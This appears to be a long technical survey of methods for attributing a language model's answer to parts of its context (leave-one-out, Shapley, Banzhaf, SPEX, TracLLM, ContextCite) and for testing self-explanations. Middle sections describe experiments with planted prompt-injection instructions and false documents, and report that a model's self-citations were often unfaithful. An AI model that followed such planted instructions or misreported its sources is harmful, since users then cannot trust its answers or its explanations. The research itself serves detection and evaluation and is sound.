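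Long contexts contain too many groups of sentences to test one by one. To find the important ones faster, SPEX assumes that few groups have large Fourier coefficients and that these groups are small. It masks carefully chosen combinations of segments so that each measurement is a sum of many coefficients, of which usually only one is large. It then repeats the measurement with shifted masks. Each shift reverses or preserves the sign of the large coefficient, depending on which segments belong to its group. An error-correcting code can then recover the group from these signs, even if some of the signs are wrong.

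Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The segments were sentences, and v measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer. The researchers used each method's scores to predict v for random ablations. The table gives R², the share of the variation in v that the predictions explained. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average v.

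| Sentences in the context | Shapley | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The Banzhaf column suggests that about half of the variation, and more in the shortest contexts, came from interactions between sentences, though estimation error may account for some of that share. The test favours Banzhaf over Shapley because random ablations keep about half of the segments, as Banzhaf does. Shapley values divide a total and are not meant to predict the effects of such ablations, as Kang and colleagues point out, so their low R² does not show that they are poor attributions.

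SPEX brought the largest gain for contexts of up to 14 sentences, where its budget of 16,128 to 21,504 model runs exceeds the number of possible ablations, so the researchers could have tried them all. For the longest contexts, SPEX used about 27,600 to 31,500 runs and raised R² from 0.53 to 0.63. With 32 to 63 sentences, a method that fitted every pair reached an R² of 0.59, slightly more than SPEX, so pairs may be enough for many questions. SPEX can still find larger groups that would be hard to find by trial and error. In one context of 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

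ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three has a large coefficient, for example, the pairs within it usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on film reviews and captioned images. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and dropped one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients. ProxySPEX masks random combinations of segments and trains a set of decision trees to predict v from the segments present. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again.

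On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The researchers also tested it on HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences and on film reviews and reading-comprehension texts of 256 to 512 words. The largest setting for HotpotQA used about 3,000 to 7,200 runs per question. Across the tasks, ProxySPEX predicted v about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one score per segment. Removing the segments it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing the linear model's selections.

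The hierarchy assumption fails in the parcel example, where the pair has a large coefficient but neither passage has one on its own. A decision tree that adds one passage at a time does not improve at its first step, so it may never reach the second. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in simulations with groups of five and no hierarchy. ProxySPEX may therefore miss the same cancelling passages that Shapley and Banzhaf score as zero.

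Thies and colleagues also train decision trees, but their method, ProxySHAP, calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices directly from the branches. This calculation stays fast for deep trees, whereas the time ProxySPEX takes to extract coefficients can grow exponentially with depth. ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors by estimating the interactions in the difference between the true v and the predicted one. The correction is noisy, and for Shapley interactions among k segments, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 segments, or for very large budgets.

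Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. The evidence for long contexts is less direct, because the language test used a film-review classifier with 14 segments, and the larger tests covered tables, graphs, and captioned images. On captioned images with 60 to 72 segments and 1,000 to 100,000 runs, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX, but the correction did not help.

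### Searching group by group

TracLLM uses groups to find single passages and does not report interactions. It splits the context in half, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in half until there are more than K groups, where K is the number of passages to report. It calculates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until each group contains one passage.

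Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds every responsible passage if three conditions hold. The answer must appear exactly when all the responsible passages are present, or exactly when at least one is. K must be at least the number of responsible passages, and v must be 1 if the model repeats its output and 0 otherwise. Since v is monotone in both cases, a group's Shapley value is positive if the group contains a responsible passage and zero if it does not. At most K groups can have positive values, so the search keeps all of them in each round.

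The same argument works for exact Banzhaf values. It fails for leave-one-out when several copies are in different groups, since all the groups then score zero.

The guarantee doesn't cover the film example, which mixes the two patterns. Suppose the context has eight passages, K is 3, and the first groups contain two passages each. If B and C share a group, that group produces the answer by itself and A's group adds nothing to any combination, so the Shapley value of A's group is zero and the search may discard A. Whether A counts as responsible can depend on its position in the context, and a model that correctly described A as an alternative source could fail the test.

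In their experiments with TracLLM, Wang and colleagues gave each passage the highest of three scores: an estimated Shapley value, a leave-one-out score and a score for the passage alone. They planted the text that caused the wrong answers, so they knew which passages were responsible. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into long documents from the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue. Planted text appeared in 94% of the passages that TracLLM reported, 94% of those reported by scoring each passage alone, and only 17% of those reported by leave-one-out.

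In another test, the wrong answer required two planted texts. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the other told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while scoring each passage alone found 14%. With two false documents that worked only together, the figures were 91% and 36%. These comparisons did not include leave-one-out, which should do well when both texts are necessary.

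Wang and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B to cite the passages that had led to its own answers. When planted instructions had caused the answer, only 21% to 25% of its citations pointed to them. For planted false documents, the figure was 61% to 74%. The model's self-explanations were therefore often unfaithful, but leave-one-out scores would have been a poor test of this. When the instruction appeared five times, most of the passages that leave-one-out ranked highest had not caused the answer, so a model that cited the right passages would usually have failed the test.

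## Estimating the scores on real models: cost, sampling and noise

For a context split into n parts, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model, while exact Shapley or Banzhaf values take 2ⁿ. With ten documents, that is 11 runs compared with 1,024. The HotpotQA questions on which Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT have about 41 sentences of context each, so leave-one-out takes about 42 runs per question, and exact Shapley values would take about 2.2 trillion. For long contexts, researchers therefore have to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values from a sample of ablations. Errors in these estimates can make a correct self-explanation fail a test.

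### Faster leave-one-out scores

Even 42 runs per answer are expensive for a large model. AttriBoT cuts the cost with four shortcuts, which researchers can combine:

- It reuses earlier work. A language model computes its intermediate results for each token from that token and the ones before it, so if the 30th sentence is missing, the results for the first 29 stay the same. In theory this halves the computation. In practice it made scoring 1.6 times as fast.
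- It scores whole paragraphs first, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and then scores the sentences in those. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- It lets a smaller model from the same family do the scoring. The scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model that had written the answers. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88.
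- It uses the small model only to discard unimportant sentences, and the large model scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences, these included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model.

Together, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times as fast as without them, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer.

These shortcuts are more reliable for finding important passages than for judging a self-explanation. A small model may need a passage for a fact that the large model can produce without it, so the small model's scores can show reliance that the large model doesn't have. Discarding sentences also changes the context the scores describe. In the film example, where passages A and B both name the director, A's score is zero while B is present but rises to 1 if the first stage discards B. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that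 such repetition was rare within HotpotQA paragraphs, but it is weak evidence about contexts with many repeated facts.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. The researcher draws a random order, adds the segments one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in v. A segment's estimate is its average credit over many orders. A truncated version, TMC-Shapley, saves runs by stopping each order once v is close to its value for the full context.

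The method converges slowly. Passage A in the film example has a Shapley value of 1/6, because it gets a credit of 1 in one sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest. Estimating this value with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 56 sampled orders. Adding six irrelevant passages to the context would not change A's value, but each order would then need nine new runs. The 56 orders would need about 500 runs, half as many as computing the exact values. With 32 runs, the researcher could complete only three orders.

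### Fitting a formula to random ablations

KernelSHAP and ContextCite get more information from each run by fitting a formula in which every segment adds a fixed amount to v. They use these amounts as the scores, so each run helps estimate the scores of all the segments.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, works as follows:

1. Draw subsets of the segments and measure v for each.
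2. Give a subset with s of the n segments the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
3. Find the formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.

With ten segments, a subset of one or nine segments has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The weight is infinite for the empty context and the full context, so the formula must match v exactly on both. This makes the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. If the fit includes every subset, the scores are exactly the Shapley values.

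ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, has a different recipe:

1. Create each ablation by keeping every sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Measure the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

In tests on question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that don't use ablations, as measured by how much the response's log-probability fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed. In another test, attack instructions were hidden in the context. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack had worked on Llama-3-8B.

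A context of 98 sentences has 98 unknown scores, so 32 measurements alone cannot determine them. The method works because usually only a few sentences matter. If k of d sentences have an effect, the number of ablations needed grows roughly as k log d. The same ablations can be reused for every statement in a response, so attributing a second statement takes very little extra computation.

### What ContextCite estimates

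ContextCite's scores are closest to Banzhaf values of the log-odds, with some shrinkage towards zero. Published descriptions of the method differ. Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of leave-one-out, and Nematov and colleagues test it as a substitute for Shapley values that takes less compute, but its algorithm fits neither description.

The link between regression and the Banzhaf value goes back to Hammer and Holzman's *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992). As Marichal and Mathonet (2010) summarise the result, Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a game under ordinary least squares. The reason is short:

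1. Across all 2ⁿ subsets, the presence of one segment is unrelated to the presence of any other.
2. When the inputs of a regression are unrelated, each coefficient is the same as it would be in a regression on that input alone. Here it is the average of v over the subsets with segment i, minus the average over the subsets without it.
3. Every subset without i has a partner that differs only by including i. The difference between the averages is therefore the average marginal contribution of i, with every set of other segments counted equally. This is the Banzhaf value.

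In the film example, the model gives its answer in four of the eight subsets with A and two of the eight without it, so A's Banzhaf value is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

ContextCite draws its ablations uniformly from all subsets, which matches the first step. The penalty then shrinks every score towards zero and gives segments with small Banzhaf values a score of exactly zero. When the context contains many copies of a fact, each copy has a small Banzhaf value, so the penalty can set all their scores to zero.

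Approximating leave-one-out scores would require ablations that keep nearly all of the context. If each segment were kept with probability t instead of 1/2, the same regression would estimate the weighted Banzhaf value for that t, which approaches the leave-one-out score as t approaches 1. Liu and colleagues do not specify this probability, but ContextCite sets it to 1/2, so its ablations of a 98-sentence context usually keep between 40 and 60 sentences. Estimating Shapley values would require KernelSHAP's weights. The choice among these scores matters little only when segments hardly interact, as in the Antarctica example.

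Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking it on a few ablations left out of the fit. If it predicts them badly, the scores may still be good estimates of Banzhaf values, and the poor fit would then indicate interactions between sources.

Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf score without a regression, as the average v over runs that include the segment minus the average over runs that omit it. For a v between 0 and 1, the standard error with m runs is at most about 1/√m, however many segments there are. That is 0.18 for 32 runs and 0.05 for 400. Distinguishing a score of 0.05 from zero could take around 1,600 runs, so a study with a low cut-off and few runs will find some influences that don't exist.

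### A test on retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues compared these methods on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, BioASQ (biomedicine) and Natural Questions (Google searches). Each question came with five documents that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that did not help, and one that was irrelevant. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, and v was the log-probability of the original answer. With only ten documents per question, the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values.

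KernelSHAP reproduced the Shapley rankings best, followed closely by ContextCite. Most methods ranked the same document first as Shapley did in more than 80% of cases.

The researchers then searched for the group of k documents whose joint removal lowered v the most, for k from 2 to 5, and checked how many of these documents were among each method's top k. On Natural Questions, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of them, depending on the model and on k. Leave-one-out found 52% to 62%. The sampling methods had these ranges:

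| Method | 32 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 67–75% | 71–79% |
| ContextCite | 65–73% | 73–82% |
| TMC-Shapley | 58–70% | 65–76% |
| Beta Shapley | 51–66% | 56–66% |

For k = 2, leave-one-out found 57% to 62% of the right documents, compared with an average of 20% for choosing two of the ten at random. For k = 5, it found 59% to 61%, compared with 50% for random choice, so its ranking of the lower places was little better than chance.

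The test involves removing documents jointly, though, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one at a time. Leave-one-out would be right by definition for k = 1, but the comparison starts at k = 2. The result is good evidence that leave-one-out is a poor guide to which documents matter as a group, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are the right ground truth for a claim about one document. Even exact Shapley values missed 20% to 30% of the most damaging group, and a researcher who has already run all 1,024 ablations can look that group up in the results.

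KernelSHAP and ContextCite probably do well because their regressions use every run to estimate each document's score. Nematov and colleagues suggest instead that the two methods do well because their linear formulas satisfy the additivity axiom. But exact Shapley values satisfy that axiom for any v, and TMC-Shapley estimates the same values with less success. ContextCite with 100 runs did as well on average as exact Shapley values, which suggests that Banzhaf values are about as good for this task, although the study did not test them directly.

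### Near-duplicates and the order of documents

For a third experiment, Nematov and colleagues wrote documents about invented places and people, so the models could not answer from memory. They made 20 sets of documents for each of three relationships and asked every question twice, once with the two useful documents in each order.

In one example, two documents described the same greeting in different words, and whichever came first got the higher score. The researchers call this position bias, but the order also changed the model's answer. When the second document moved to the front, the answer switched to that document's wording, "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Since v was the probability of that exact answer, the document with the same wording supported it more.

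The unequal scores may therefore be correct. The probability of an exact text can preserve some evidence of which copy the model used, unlike the yes-or-no v in the film example. A self-explanation that named only the first document would then be right about where the wording came from, even though the second document contained the same fact.

All the methods also found both documents when each document supplied a different half of the answer. Nematov and colleagues note that such a pair can look the same as a pair of duplicates, because in both cases one document scores high and the other slightly lower.

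### Why the bridging document scores low

The third relationship was a two-step chain. One question was how much the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon earns. Document A identified the actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gave Vael's salary as about 50 million credits. Answering requires both documents, but every method scored B much higher than A. This gap appeared on average in all three models, and in the Aethelon example it remained when the order of the documents was reversed.

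The Shapley axioms cannot be the cause. If neither document had any value without the other, the symmetry axiom would require equal scores. With two documents and no others, the difference between their scores is always

score(B) − score(A) = v({B}) − v({A})

under leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf alike. The gap must therefore come from v, which is higher with B alone than with A alone.

This happens because v scores a fixed text. The model had answered that the most popular actor on Aethelon, Lyra Vael, earns about 50 million credits. To calculate the probability of this text, the researchers give the model the answer word by word and measure the probability it assigns to each next word. By the time the model predicts the salary, its input already includes the part of the answer that names Lyra Vael as the most popular actor, so it no longer needs A for that fact.

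Some invented log-probabilities (base 10) show the effect:

| Documents present | Name | Salary | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| A | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B makes the salary certain and also makes the name likely, because it mentions only one actor. A helps only with the name. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, while Shapley and Banzhaf both give A a 2 and B a 4. B scores 2 higher than A under all three methods.

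Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a researcher attributes only the second sentence, ContextCite may find no source for it, because the age follows from the first sentence of the response.

A fixed answer text can therefore make a self-explanation that truthfully names a bridging document look false. One remedy is to have the model write a new answer after each ablation and check whether it gives the same salary. The scores could still differ, since a model that sees only B might guess that Vael is the actor in question, but the name in the old answer could no longer prompt that guess.

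### Noise and the safety margin

Generating new answers makes v vary randomly again. Wang and Jia studied the same problem in scores for training examples, where v is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of the examples. Training is partly random, so the same subset can produce different accuracies. Across five repetitions on an image dataset, the rankings of the examples were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation between repetitions of about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley.

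Wang and Jia define a safety margin to compare how well different rules withstand such noise. It applies to pairs of segments i and j that are clearly different, meaning that adding i raises v by at least τ more than adding j does, on average over all sets of other segments of a given size, for every possible size. The safety margin is the smallest change to v that can reverse or erase the order of such a pair, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes over all subsets.

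Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. Its margin is 2^(n/2 − 1) times that of leave-one-out. With ten segments, the Banzhaf margin is 16 times that of leave-one-out, and the Shapley margin is 5.8 times. An error in v does the most damage when it falls on a subset with a high weight. Leave-one-out relies on a few subsets, so an error in one of them can reverse a ranking. Banzhaf gives all subsets the same weight, so an error does no more damage on one subset than on another. Wang and Jia also prove that noise changes Banzhaf scores less than those of any other semivalue, which matters for a test with a cut-off.

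Li and Yu (2023) reach a different conclusion in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*. The safety margin assumes the worst possible noise, whereas they model noise with a particular structure. In their model, the variance depends on which items are present. With a for the variance factor of an absent item, b for that of a present one and c for the covariance between the two states, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

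t = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

If a and b are equal, t is 1/2 and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf value. If missing items make v noisier, t is higher, and the rule gives more weight to nearly complete sets.

Their experiments support the idea that no single t is always best. They repeated the valuation ten times on each of 20 datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed. The most consistent t was below 1/2 on 16 datasets, above 1/2 on three, and equal to 1/2 (the ordinary Banzhaf value) on one. On one dataset, t = 0.8 gave an average rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for Banzhaf and 0.26 for Shapley.

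Two details weaken the comparison. The researchers picked the best of 21 values of t after seeing the results, which favours the weighted family. They also estimated Shapley values from random orders, so some of the inconsistency in those values probably comes from sampling error rather than noise in v.

### What carries over to sampled answers

The safety-margin theorem holds for any v, so it also applies to context segments. Its practical importance depends on how the researcher measures v. If v is the probability of a fixed answer, it has almost none of the noise that Wang and Jia worried about, and the only error left comes from testing some of the subsets rather than all of them.

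Newly written answers do add noise, but repeating a run takes much less compute than in data valuation, where each repetition means training another model. Averaging repeated runs narrows the gap between the rules. The runs needed for exact Banzhaf values of ten segments would be enough to repeat each of the 11 leave-one-out prompts about 93 times. If the noise is independent and equally large in every run, averaging those repetitions shrinks Banzhaf's 16-fold advantage over leave-one-out to about 1.7-fold.

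The theorem also doesn't cover many of the pairs on which the rules disagree, because it applies only to pairs that differ by at least τ at every set size. No pair in the film example qualifies, since no passage produces the answer on its own and all four therefore have the same effect when the context is otherwise empty. A duplicated passage and an irrelevant one don't qualify as a pair either, because they have the same effect whenever another copy of the duplicate is present.

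Li and Yu's formula is harder to transfer because it assumes a simpler pattern of noise. If v is 1 when the model gives its original answer and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of one run is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. The noise is then small when the model almost always or almost never gives that answer. It may peak in half-empty contexts, which would be bad for Banzhaf.

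A score's robustness is also a poor reason to choose it as ground truth. Li and Yu found that the value of t with the most consistent rankings was usually not the one that best detected wrong labels in the data. In the film example, all four passages score zero at t = 0. Those scores would be very stable, but they would miss everything the model relied on.

### When leave-one-out is enough

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rules that need more computation are worth using. They compared leave-one-out with Shapley and two related values, Owen and Myerson, which account for how the agents are grouped or connected. The teams had four to six language-model agents and worked on tasks such as programming and office work. A team's value was its average success rate, and they aimed to find the agents that limited it.

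The rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley averaged 0.66 to 0.82, depending on whether the researchers removed an agent or changed it in some other way. The other rules used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Removing or changing the top-ranked agents had about the same effect on the team whichever rule had produced the ranking.

Agreement was more stable when the team had an essential member, such as the only agent that wrote code. Almost every team fails without that agent, so all the rules rank it first. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. On the office tasks, where two agents had the same role, leave-one-out gave most agents a score near zero, and its correlation with Shapley was only 0.10 to 0.50. Jiang and colleagues similarly found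 that the correlation disappears when every agent has a clone, and they left redundant teams out of their main evaluation because they expected leave-one-out to fail there for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

Lu and colleagues also tried a method that takes even less computation, in which a language model predicted how the team would do without a given agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they were too optimistic. Predicted ablations are therefore a poor replacement for real ones, and using a more capable model did not reliably improve them.

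The main result supports using leave-one-out to find a bottleneck, but a high rank correlation is weak support for using it to check a complete list of sources. In the film example, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley is 0.82, as high as the best average in the study. Both scores rank C first, but "A, B and C" is a faithful explanation according to only one of them.

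## From scores to a verdict on an explanation

Scores are numbers and a self-explanation is usually a list of names, so a researcher has to convert one into the other before comparing them. Different conversions can lead to different verdicts, even with the same scoring rule.

### Counting the film example by hand

In the film example, the model answers "Bergen" if it has C, which gives the director's birthplace, and at least one of A and B, which both name her. D scores 0 under every rule, and leaving it out does not affect the other scores.

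Leave-one-out gives C a score of 1 and the other two 0, since only the removal of C loses the answer.

For the Shapley value, the three passages can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Passage that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the answer in four of the six orders and scores 2/3. A and B do so in one order each and score 1/6.

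For the Banzhaf value, each passage can join four sets of the other two:

| Passage | Sets to which it adds 1 | Sets to which it adds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | {C} | ∅, {B}, {B, C} |
| B | {C} | ∅, {A}, {A, C} |
| C | {A}, {B}, {A, B} | ∅ |

C therefore scores 3/4, and A and B score 1/4 each.

### Four explanations and two ground truths

The simplest method is to set a threshold and treat the passages that score above it as the ground truth. With a threshold of 0.2, leave-one-out and Shapley select only C, while Banzhaf selects A, B and C. With a threshold of zero, Shapley and Banzhaf both select all three, while leave-one-out still selects only C.

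Precision is the share of the passages named in the explanation that belong to the ground truth, so false attributions lower it. Recall is the share of the ground-truth passages that the explanation names, so omissions lower it. An exact match requires both to be 1.

| Self-explanation | Precision and recall if the truth is C | Precision and recall if the truth is A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| "C" | 1 and 1 (exact match) | 1 and 1/3 |
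| "A and C" | 1/2 and 1 | 1 and 2/3 |
| "A, B and C" | 1/3 and 1 | 1 and 1 (exact match) |
| "A and B" | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2/3 |

The explanation "A and C" is never an exact match, although these two passages are enough for the answer and neither is superfluous. Changing the threshold would not help, because A and B have equal scores under any rule that satisfies symmetry, so any threshold selects both or neither.

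Precision and recall also weight all passages equally. If the truth is A, B and C, then "A and B" and "A and C" score the same, even if C is the only passage the answer cannot do without. Precision alone is weaker still, because it cannot detect omissions. *NeuroFaith* (2025) defines faithfulness as the share of concepts in an explanation that have a positive attribution score inside the model. Applied to passages with Shapley or Banzhaf scores, this measure would give "A and B" full marks, and a model could do well on it by naming only the passage it was most confident about.

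### Sets that are enough for the answer

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets. A subset of the input is sufficient if the model gives the same prediction from it alone, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The film example has two minimal sufficient subsets, {A, C} and {B, C}. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it is in no minimal sufficient subset, so only D is irrelevant in this example.

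These sets explain the two ground truths in the table. C is in both minimal sufficient sets, and leave-one-out selects exactly the passages that are in all of them. A, B and C are each in at least one, and Shapley and Banzhaf scores are above zero for exactly those passages. This holds whenever v is 0 or 1, the full context produces the answer and extra passages never destroy it:

1. If some minimal sufficient set lacks a passage, the answer survives without that passage, and its leave-one-out score is 0.
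2. If every minimal sufficient set contains the passage, removing it breaks them all, and its score is 1.
3. A passage in at least one minimal sufficient set raises v from 0 to 1 when it joins the rest of that set, so its Shapley and Banzhaf scores are positive.
4. A passage that is in none of these sets never raises v, so it scores 0 under both.

"C" therefore lists what all the sufficient sets share, "A, B and C" lists everything that appears in any of them, and "A and C" gives one complete set.

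Camburu and colleagues argue that a single prediction can have more than one correct explanation of this kind. They use toy models whose simple written rules show how each prediction arises. One model scores what a beer review says about taste. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing." a score of 0.6, and would give it the same score with only one of the adjectives. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective, the same proportions as for C, A and B.

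A second toy model returns 0.9 if a film review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review that describes a film as nice and very good, the model returns 0.9 because of "very good". However, the Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and only 0.12 for "very", so a threshold of 0.2 would select "good" and "nice". Leave-one-out gives "very" and "good" 0.2 each and "nice" 0, which matches the rule that the model applied. Shapley values would therefore be the wrong ground truth here for a self-explanation that reports which rule applied. They do reflect that the model would have fallen back on "nice" if "good" had been missing.

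Sufficient sets can mislead too. The taste model links each adjective to the nearest word for taste, smell or appearance. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell, but if only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" remain, the model links them and the pair counts as sufficient. Shapley values separate the two occurrences of "amazing" better, with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

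### Taking the top k

A researcher can avoid a threshold by selecting the k highest-scoring passages, but must then choose k. In its tests, *MaxShapley* sets k to the number of sources that human annotators marked as relevant. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) in effect sets k to one, since it trains models on one-word explanations built from the most influential word, which it finds by erasing words.

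If k is the number of passages the model named, the test cannot detect omissions. Under Shapley and Banzhaf, "C" is correct because C has the highest score, and "A, B and C" is correct because those are the top three. "A and C" is correct only if the tie between A and B breaks in favour of A, so with a noisy v the verdict would be close to random. Under leave-one-out, A, B and D all tie for second place, so the top two could even be C and D.

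### Comparing rankings

Rank correlation requires the model to rank or score the passages. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. The tau-b variant corrects for ties.

Suppose the model ranks the passages C, A, B, D. Five of the six pairs agree with the Shapley ranking and the sixth is a tie, so tau-b is 0.91. Only three pairs agree with leave-one-out and the others are ties, so tau-b is 0.71. The model reverses no pair in either case, and tau-b is below 1 only because the model ranks passages that the rule scores equally. Shapley and Banzhaf produce the same ranking here, so rank correlation does not distinguish them, although they select different passages at a threshold of 0.2.

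*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared two self-explanations of a model's decision about whether two records described the same thing. The model scored whole attributes of the records in one explanation and single tokens in the other. The researchers averaged the token scores within each attribute and compared the two attribute rankings using Kendall's tau. The correlation was often close to zero. This casts doubt on the self-explanations, but averaging may account for part of the mismatch, since a long attribute with one decisive word gets a low average.

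People who use attribution tools seem to care more about which features rank highest than about exact values. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). When asked what makes two explanations disagree, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, which is a good reason to be wary of applying one threshold, such as 0.2, to all three rules.

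### Shares and signs

Some self-explanations describe how much each passage mattered, and checking them requires scores expressed as shares. Shapley values add up to the total effect of the context, so C's 2/3 is already a share. Banzhaf scores add up to 5/4, and dividing by that sum gives C 60% and A and B 20% each. Leave-one-out gives C 100%. When every passage is a duplicate, leave-one-out scores add up to zero and can't be converted to shares.

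Normalising can also change which passages pass a threshold. The Banzhaf scores of A and B fall from 0.25 to exactly 0.2, which is no longer above the threshold, so only C is selected.

Negative scores need separate treatment. Suppose the film context also had a passage E stating that Solberg was born in Oslo, and the model still answered "Bergen", but with less confidence. E would have a negative score. Krishna and colleagues choose top features by absolute value, and a ground truth built that way could include E. A model that left E out of its "RELIED ON:" line would then be marked wrong for omitting it, even though the model had answered against E. A list of what an answer relied on should be checked only against positive scores. Negative scores are suited to checking a statement such as "despite E".

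How a study treats zero also matters. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) counts positive, negative and zero as three different signs. By that measure, leave-one-out and Shapley disagree about the signs of A and B, even though neither rule gives A or B a negative score.

### Balanced accuracy and cases left unscored

Most passages in a long context have no influence, so a model that always wrote "none" would be right about most of them. In one of the question sets that Zhou and colleagues used, 21% of the scored cases for the untrained Qwen3-8B were influential, so always writing "none" would have been right 79% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the share of influential passages that the model names and the share of non-influential passages that it leaves out. A model that names everything or nothing scores 0.5.

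Balanced accuracy penalizes false attributions less when there are many non-influential passages. If only C is influential, the explanation "A, B and C" correctly leaves out one of three non-influential passages and has a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Six more non-influential passages would raise this to 0.89 with the same two false attributions, while precision would stay at 1/3.

Every threshold also produces borderline cases, which Zhou and colleagues leave unscored. Each piece of information in their tests points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer, they run it four more times without the piece. They label the piece influential if the model gives the same answer in at most one of those runs, and non-influential if it does so in at least three. If it does so in two, they drop the case, which happened for 1% to about 6% of user suggestions. When they simulated new sets of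 four runs, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same.

A band of this kind is a sensible way to handle random variation, but it can hide real disagreement. If a researcher excluded scores between 0.1 and 0.3, A and B would drop out under both Shapley and Banzhaf. The explanations "C", "A and C" and "A, B and C" would then all get perfect scores. The scores of A and B are exact here, so the only uncertainty is whether they should count as reliance.

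### Which verdicts survive a change of scale

Multiplying v by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, while moving from probability to log-probability can change the scores unevenly. The conversions differ in how well they withstand these changes:

| Basis of the verdict | v multiplied by a positive number | v moved to another increasing scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold above zero | can change | can change |
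| Any score above zero, if v is monotone | stays | stays |
| Rank or sign, leave-one-out | stays | stays |
| Rank or sign, Shapley or Banzhaf | stays | can change |
| Shares | stay | can change |

In the film example, the verdict from a fixed threshold depends on the scale of v. Suppose v is a base-10 log-probability that is 0 when the model has what it needs and −2 when it does not. All the scores double, and A's Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/3. With the threshold still at 0.2, Shapley now selects A, B and C instead of C alone. The explanation "C" is no longer an exact match, although the model has not changed.

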